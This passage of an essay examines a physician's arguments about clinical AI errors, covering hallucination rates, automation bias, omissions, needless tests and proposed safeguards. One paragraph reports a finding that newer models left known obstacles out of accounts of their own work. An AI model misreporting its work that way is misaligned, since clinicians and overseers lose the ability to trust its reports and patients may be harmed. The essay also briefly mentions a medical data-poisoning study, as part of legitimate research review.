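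Such a check should catch a draft that puts the pain of appendicitis on the left, since the correct side appears so often in medical writing. It is much less likely to catch an error about something the model never learned, because the same model with the same gaps is doing the checking, and calling it an emergency physician does not give it new knowledge. If a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the check removes six of them, the four that remain are probably the most convincing, since they passed the check.

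Unlike self-checking, search gives the model an outside source. Kim and colleagues found that both search and step-by-step reasoning reduced medical hallucinations, though a significant number remained. Roustan and Bastardot warn clinicians that a search plug-in doesn't guarantee accuracy and needs as much scrutiny as the model itself. If a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will guess. The model may also misread a good paper that the search finds, as in the University of Wisconsin's examples from OpenEvidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work that *Nature* published in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call retrieval and self-verification effective but say that hallucinations persist in the best models.

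### Training data and medical models

Bad training data is a second cause of error, and Walker spent more time on it than on prediction. His examples included the data-poisoning study from New York University, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. Kalai and colleagues also list false training data as a cause, but note that later training removes some of the resulting errors, such as common misconceptions.

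Walker also worried about models trained on text written by other models. He thought common expressions would crowd out rarer ones, until "chest pain" appeared so often in a model's training text that the model no longer treated "chest pressure" as a synonym. He admitted that he did not know the technical details and offered no evidence that this had happened to a medical product. The example is still well chosen, because many patients having a heart attack report pressure but deny pain.

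The evidence so far is against the prediction Walker passed on about medicine-only models. Kim and colleagues compared eleven models and found that the general-purpose ones did better than the medical ones. They counted any misleading medical content as a hallucination, a broad definition that would include the rocuronium answer. The prediction does make sense if irrelevant or unreliable text is part of the problem, since medicine-only models would not need to know about subjects such as meatball recipes or Napoleon.

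Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether models would accept false medical claims that somebody else had written. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, such as advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 invented cases that physicians had checked. The abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief's *AI medical diagnoses may include fake health info*, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts; Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading models and more than a million.

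With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim 31.7% of the time. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes, 8.9% for social media, and about 5% for the invented cases, as estimated from the totals. Hospital notes supplied 100,000 of the 158,000 neutral prompts, so the average mostly reflects them. Models also varied widely. ChatGPT-4o accepted about 10% of the claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, accepted 63.6%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones.

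The wording affected acceptance even when the claim stayed the same. Adding that everyone believed the claim reduced acceptance to 11.9%, while attributing it to an expert raised acceptance slightly, to 34.6%. This is good evidence for the second step of Walker's argument, since a false recommendation in a discharge note looks just like a true one. The results also show that the error rate is not fixed. In an earlier Mount Sinai study, chatbots wrote detailed explanations of medical terms that the researchers had made up. A one-sentence warning about possible inaccuracies lowered the error rate, according to *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

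The Mount Sinai comparison doesn't settle the prediction, because its medical models were general models with additional training rather than models trained only on medicine. The additional training may itself have caused some of their hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Their own theory also gives a reason to doubt the prediction, because removing the meatball recipes from the training data does not make a rare drug interaction appear more often in the medical literature.

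### Error rates of recent models

Walker's impression that hallucinations were declining has held up, although the decline has not been steady. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for three reasoning models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
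| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor on both measures. The second column is more useful to physicians, who read whole answers rather than single claims. At GPT-5.2's rate, a physician who asked 20 questions during a shift would get, on average, slightly more than one answer with a major error. That calculation assumes clinical questions are as easy as ordinary ones, and an AI grader with web access produced the figures.

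GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and developers have released several stronger models since. The new system cards don't provide a single hallucination rate that could replace its figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists factual hallucinations, input hallucinations and resistance to false premises as separate measures, and reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly all the honesty tests. Health scores also need care, since OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, less than three weeks after publishing them. It had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

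Newer models can also mislead without inventing anything. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In a hospital, a model with this fault might summarise a patient's records without mentioning that it could not open the letter from her cardiologist.

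## Why confident errors endanger patients, and what Walker asks of AI tools

Physicians work with unreliable information all day, and Walker thinks they are good at it. In "Medicine Was Never Clean", Walker describes a heart monitor that reports ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, when the patient has a tremor and is reading a book. A radiologist may describe a shadow on a chest x-ray only as a "possible infiltrate". A risk score may come from a study of 43-year-old men when the patient is an 81-year-old woman with nine other illnesses. Walker calls clinicians "professional filters" of such information.

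The filter depends on what he calls legible uncertainty, doubt that the user can see, as in a radiologist's hedged report or a methods section that lists who took part in the study. Walker argues that generative AI often gives no such signs. It may recommend one treatment based on a large randomised trial and another based on a case series (reports on a few patients, no comparison group), and sound like a senior physician both times. If the answer is wrong, nothing in the wording prompts a physician to check it, and she will probably catch the error only if she already knows enough to recognise it. Walker would accept imperfect AI if it disclosed its imperfections.

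This argument needs evidence on two points: that physicians often accept wrong advice from a model, and that confident wording is the reason.

### Trials of wrong advice

The first point has good support. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and all were free to ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

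Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so the difference on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the danger a "fluency trap", which is close to Walker's view. But both groups in the trial read ChatGPT's recommendations, and the researchers varied whether the advice was right, not how confident it sounded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluent language a plausible concern, but says none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

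In an experiment described in the same review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggested grade was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Automation bias therefore does not require confident prose, though such prose may make it worse. Walker could fairly reply that a grade alone also gives no indication of uncertainty.

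A study of skin disease comes closer to testing legibility. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions alone and then look at an answer from CORA, a retrieval system that displays passages from its sources. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

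In 48 decisions, however, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when no passage seemed to support CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 when at least one did. This fits Walker's argument, because physicians caught far more of the errors when the weakness was visible. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

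### The apparent precision of risk scores

MDCalc's own products can also hide uncertainty. The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern had used the RASP score, which estimates the risk of HIV after a needle-stick injury, with many patients. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023), he reports that MDCalc showed a specific figure with no confidence interval or indication that it might be wrong. The only source he could find was a 2003 paper that explained how to use the score but not how it was created. He concluded that the score was probably "just made up".

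"Medicine Was Never Clean" contains a partial reply. Walker writes that the methods section reveals a score's limits "if you look", and Morgenstern found the problem by looking. He could not have checked a chatbot's unsourced sentence that way. But a physician treating an injured colleague sees the number, not the methods section, and Walker's complaint about AI concerns what the user sees. Unless MDCalc has changed the page since 2023, the site fails Walker's test for this score.

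Morgenstern also doubts that well-studied rules improve care. In a trial of the Canadian CT Head Rule, the share of patients who had a scan rose from 63% to 76% at six emergency departments that adopted it, and from 68% to 74% at six that did not. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the rule was supposed to reduce scanning and did not. An AI tool that applied the rule perfectly would avoid the resident's mistake in Habboushe's story, but it might still not improve care.

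### Omitted advice

Walker's essay is about false or poorly supported statements. A tool can also do harm by leaving something out, and a physician can't detect an omission from the tone of the answer.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of error in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. Doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence and called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

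| Error | Rate | Total | Major |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 1.47% of note sentences | 191 | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1,712 | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Both rates depended heavily on the prompts. Rewriting one set of prompts reduced major omissions from 61 across 25 notes to zero. Another change, having the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The study used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current scribes.

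When models give advice, most of their severe errors are also omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care physician had written to a specialist for help. Specialists and other physicians rated the benefit and harm of taking or not taking each of 4,249 possible actions. They tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, and following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test.

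That share may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, contrary to the NYU finding that specialised products did worse than general models. A tool that searches guidelines may produce more complete plans without answering every kind of question better.

Evidence from clinics also suggests that hallucinations are not the main hazard. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where the system was part of the medical record. Reviewers found hallucinations in 3.4% of encounters, mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. They found harmful recommendations in 7.8%, or 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record.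 In 118 encounters, however, the clinicians' first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version.

These results support Walker's broader claim that the dangerous faults are the ones a physician cannot see. They also suggest that reducing hallucinations alone would leave most of the harm in place.

### Needless tests

An AI tool can avoid omissions by recommending more, but Walker worries about that too. He told Dirty White Coat that a physician who diagnoses a sprained ankle is nearly always right. An AI tool might still suggest considering a septic joint, an infection that can destroy cartilage. Someone who could not tell the two conditions apart might put a needle into the ankle and order more tests, when the patient needed reassurance, ibuprofen and a bandage.

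In a later, milder case, Walker himself missed a step while hiking outside Lisbon and hurt his left ankle. In "Leave Some Stones Unturned" he writes that every AI tool he showed it to advised an x-ray. He did not get one. According to MDCalc's *Ottawa Ankle Rule*, a patient with ankle pain needs an x-ray if certain parts of the ankle bones are tender, or if the patient could not take four steps either just after the injury or in the emergency department. A picture of a swollen ankle doesn't show either of these things, so the tools would have been more useful if they had asked Walker where it hurt when he pressed and whether he could walk.

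The ankle case is a single anecdote, and people without medical training might be wise to accept the x-ray. Pressure to test also comes from sources other than AI. Walker's essay "Don't Just Do Something" opens with a teenager who meets all five NEXUS criteria for skipping neck imaging, and whose angry father mentions that he is a lawyer.

In NOHARM, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model's advice. This may not count against Walker here, because those cases had already puzzled a physician enough to consult a specialist. Wu and colleagues also told their raters to ignore financial costs, and many wasteful actions fell into an "uncertain" category that carries no harm rating. A developer training a model to score well on this benchmark would therefore have little reason to discourage a harmless but unnecessary x-ray.

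### Advice for physicians

Walker's advice in January 2025 was to "consider but verify". He preferred this to "trust but verify" because nobody could yet say how accurate the models were. His comparison with Wikipedia implied the same advice. Wikipedia is easier to verify, though, because everyone sees the same page and can inspect its references and past edits, while a chatbot may write a new answer for each user.

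Walker's comparison of ChatGPT to an intern also has a weakness. An attending, the senior physician in charge, overrules an intern partly because she knows the speaker is an intern. Nineteen months after making the comparison, Walker wrote that AI prose "sounds like a senior attending", which is a good reason to think physicians will find AI harder to overrule than an intern.

Walker wanted his AI scribe to have a physician sign every order, which leaves the decision with somebody who can examine the patient. But the Kenyan clinicians also made the final decisions, and more than half of the harmful recommendations still reached the record. A signature is a weak safeguard when nothing alerts the physician to a mistake, and checking every statement would use up the time the tool was meant to save.

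### The Trust Layer

"The Trust Layer" shifts more of the work to the tool's builders. Walker compares AI to surgery before the sterile field, when a surgeon could remove a tumour and lose the patient to infection two weeks later. Blood transfusion likewise needed typing and screening. Walker argues that both could spread widely only after somebody had made them safe, and that clinical AI will stall without a similar trust layer.

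This is doubtful as a prediction. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who already use language models, and call the models one of the most rapidly adopted decision support tools in history. Hospitals may still hesitate for the reasons Walker gives, such as unclear liability, but many physicians have not waited. His five requirements make more sense as a standard for safe use.

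Walker first asks for evidence that a physician can trace and grade. Such a tool would link each claim to the exact passage behind it and state the study's type, its size and who ran it. These details would expose an invented citation or a recommendation that rests on a case series. Walker complains of products that vendors called "validated" on the basis of 17 patients or of research by their own developers. A link alone is not enough, because CORA's sources could be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same topic, and warn users when a search has found little.

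The next requirement is that answers respond to relevant details about the patient and ignore irrelevant ones. Developers can test this by altering one detail at a time. Changing a head-injury patient's age from 64 to 65 should change the answer under the Canadian CT Head Rule, but adding an irrelevant old illness should not. Wu and colleagues tested models on ten variants of every case, each with a change that specialists had judged irrelevant to the recommendations, and every model did worse on the variants. The same method could detect sycophancy by checking whether a model's advice shifts when the physician mentions her own guess.

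The third item on the list is legible uncertainty. Walker's example is a good consultant's note, in which the consultant gives a best recommendation but admits when the case is "uncharted territory". For the 81-year-old woman, a tool might report her score and add that the study included nobody like her. This warning would catch advice that stretches the evidence too far, but not an error in which the model had high confidence. It would also fail if every answer carried the same warning. Walker mentions physicians who have seen alerts in electronic records "become wallpaper". Warnings have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, which developers can measure.

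Walker also wants an accountability structure that people can understand, so that somebody can find an error after it happens. His test is to ask, "if this is wrong, who knows, and who fixes it?" In practice, the structure might be a log of the model version, the information it received, its answer and what the physician did with it, plus a named person who investigates complaints. This wouldn't protect the first patient who received a wrong dose, but it could protect the next one and show whether a misheard drug name came from the scribe or from the doctor.

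The last requirement is reasoning that a physician can inspect and dispute. For a HEART score, the tool would list the points for each item, and anyone who knew the age bands would notice if it wrongly gave a 64-year-old man two points for age. Free-text explanations are riskier because a persuasive paragraph may only add to the fluency that Walker distrusts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

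None of the five directly addresses omissions, since a tool could document every sentence of an answer that left out the most important test. The "guardian angel" that Walker described in 2025 comes closer, because it would check for anything the physician had missed. Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that having one model review another's work could reduce potential harm, but only with a strong final reviewer. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, probably because they missed different things.

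### Whether AI should work alone

All of Walker's proposals keep a physician in charge. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the health-technology entrepreneur Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla have challenged the idea that a physician should be in charge in a Perspective in *JAMA*. According to the physician Lukasz Kowalczyk's summary in an October 2026 essay for MDCalc, they argue that autonomous AI may eventually provide better cognitive care (work such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, as opposed to procedures) than physicians, or than physicians working with AI.

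There is evidence for their view. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials, published between 2024 and 2026, in which physicians with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. Medical Economics reports a similar conclusion from a 2025 review of 52 studies, along with two possible explanations. Experts tend to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI may lose skill.

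NOHARM included a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a similar result in a trial of an AI alert system. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 alert messages as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet judged that clinicians' responses were not justified in 71.6% of the encounters. Walker worries about bad advice that physicians fail to catch. In these studies, clinicians also disregarded a great deal of good advice, a problem he does not consider in his essay.

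Physicians can still add to what the model does. Wu and colleagues calculated that physicians who had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans would have done better than either the model or the physicians alone, so each caught things that the other missed. The cases were also written, which means somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record. Walker says the tests leave out that step.

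Kowalczyk calls the *JAMA* argument serious but objects that a company cannot count the savings from replacing physicians while leaving someone else to pay for the legal risk physicians now carry. That risk currently tends to stay with physicians even when they use AI. *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (Medical Economics, 2025) describes a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin, who warn that physicians may have to answer for AI-assisted decisions they do not fully understand.

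Kowalczyk's objection is about who pays for mistakes and doesn't address whether AI makes fewer of them. A company could meet the objection by accepting liability for an autonomous system. Its insurers would then want to know how often the system seriously harms real patients, which can't be determined from scores on written cases.
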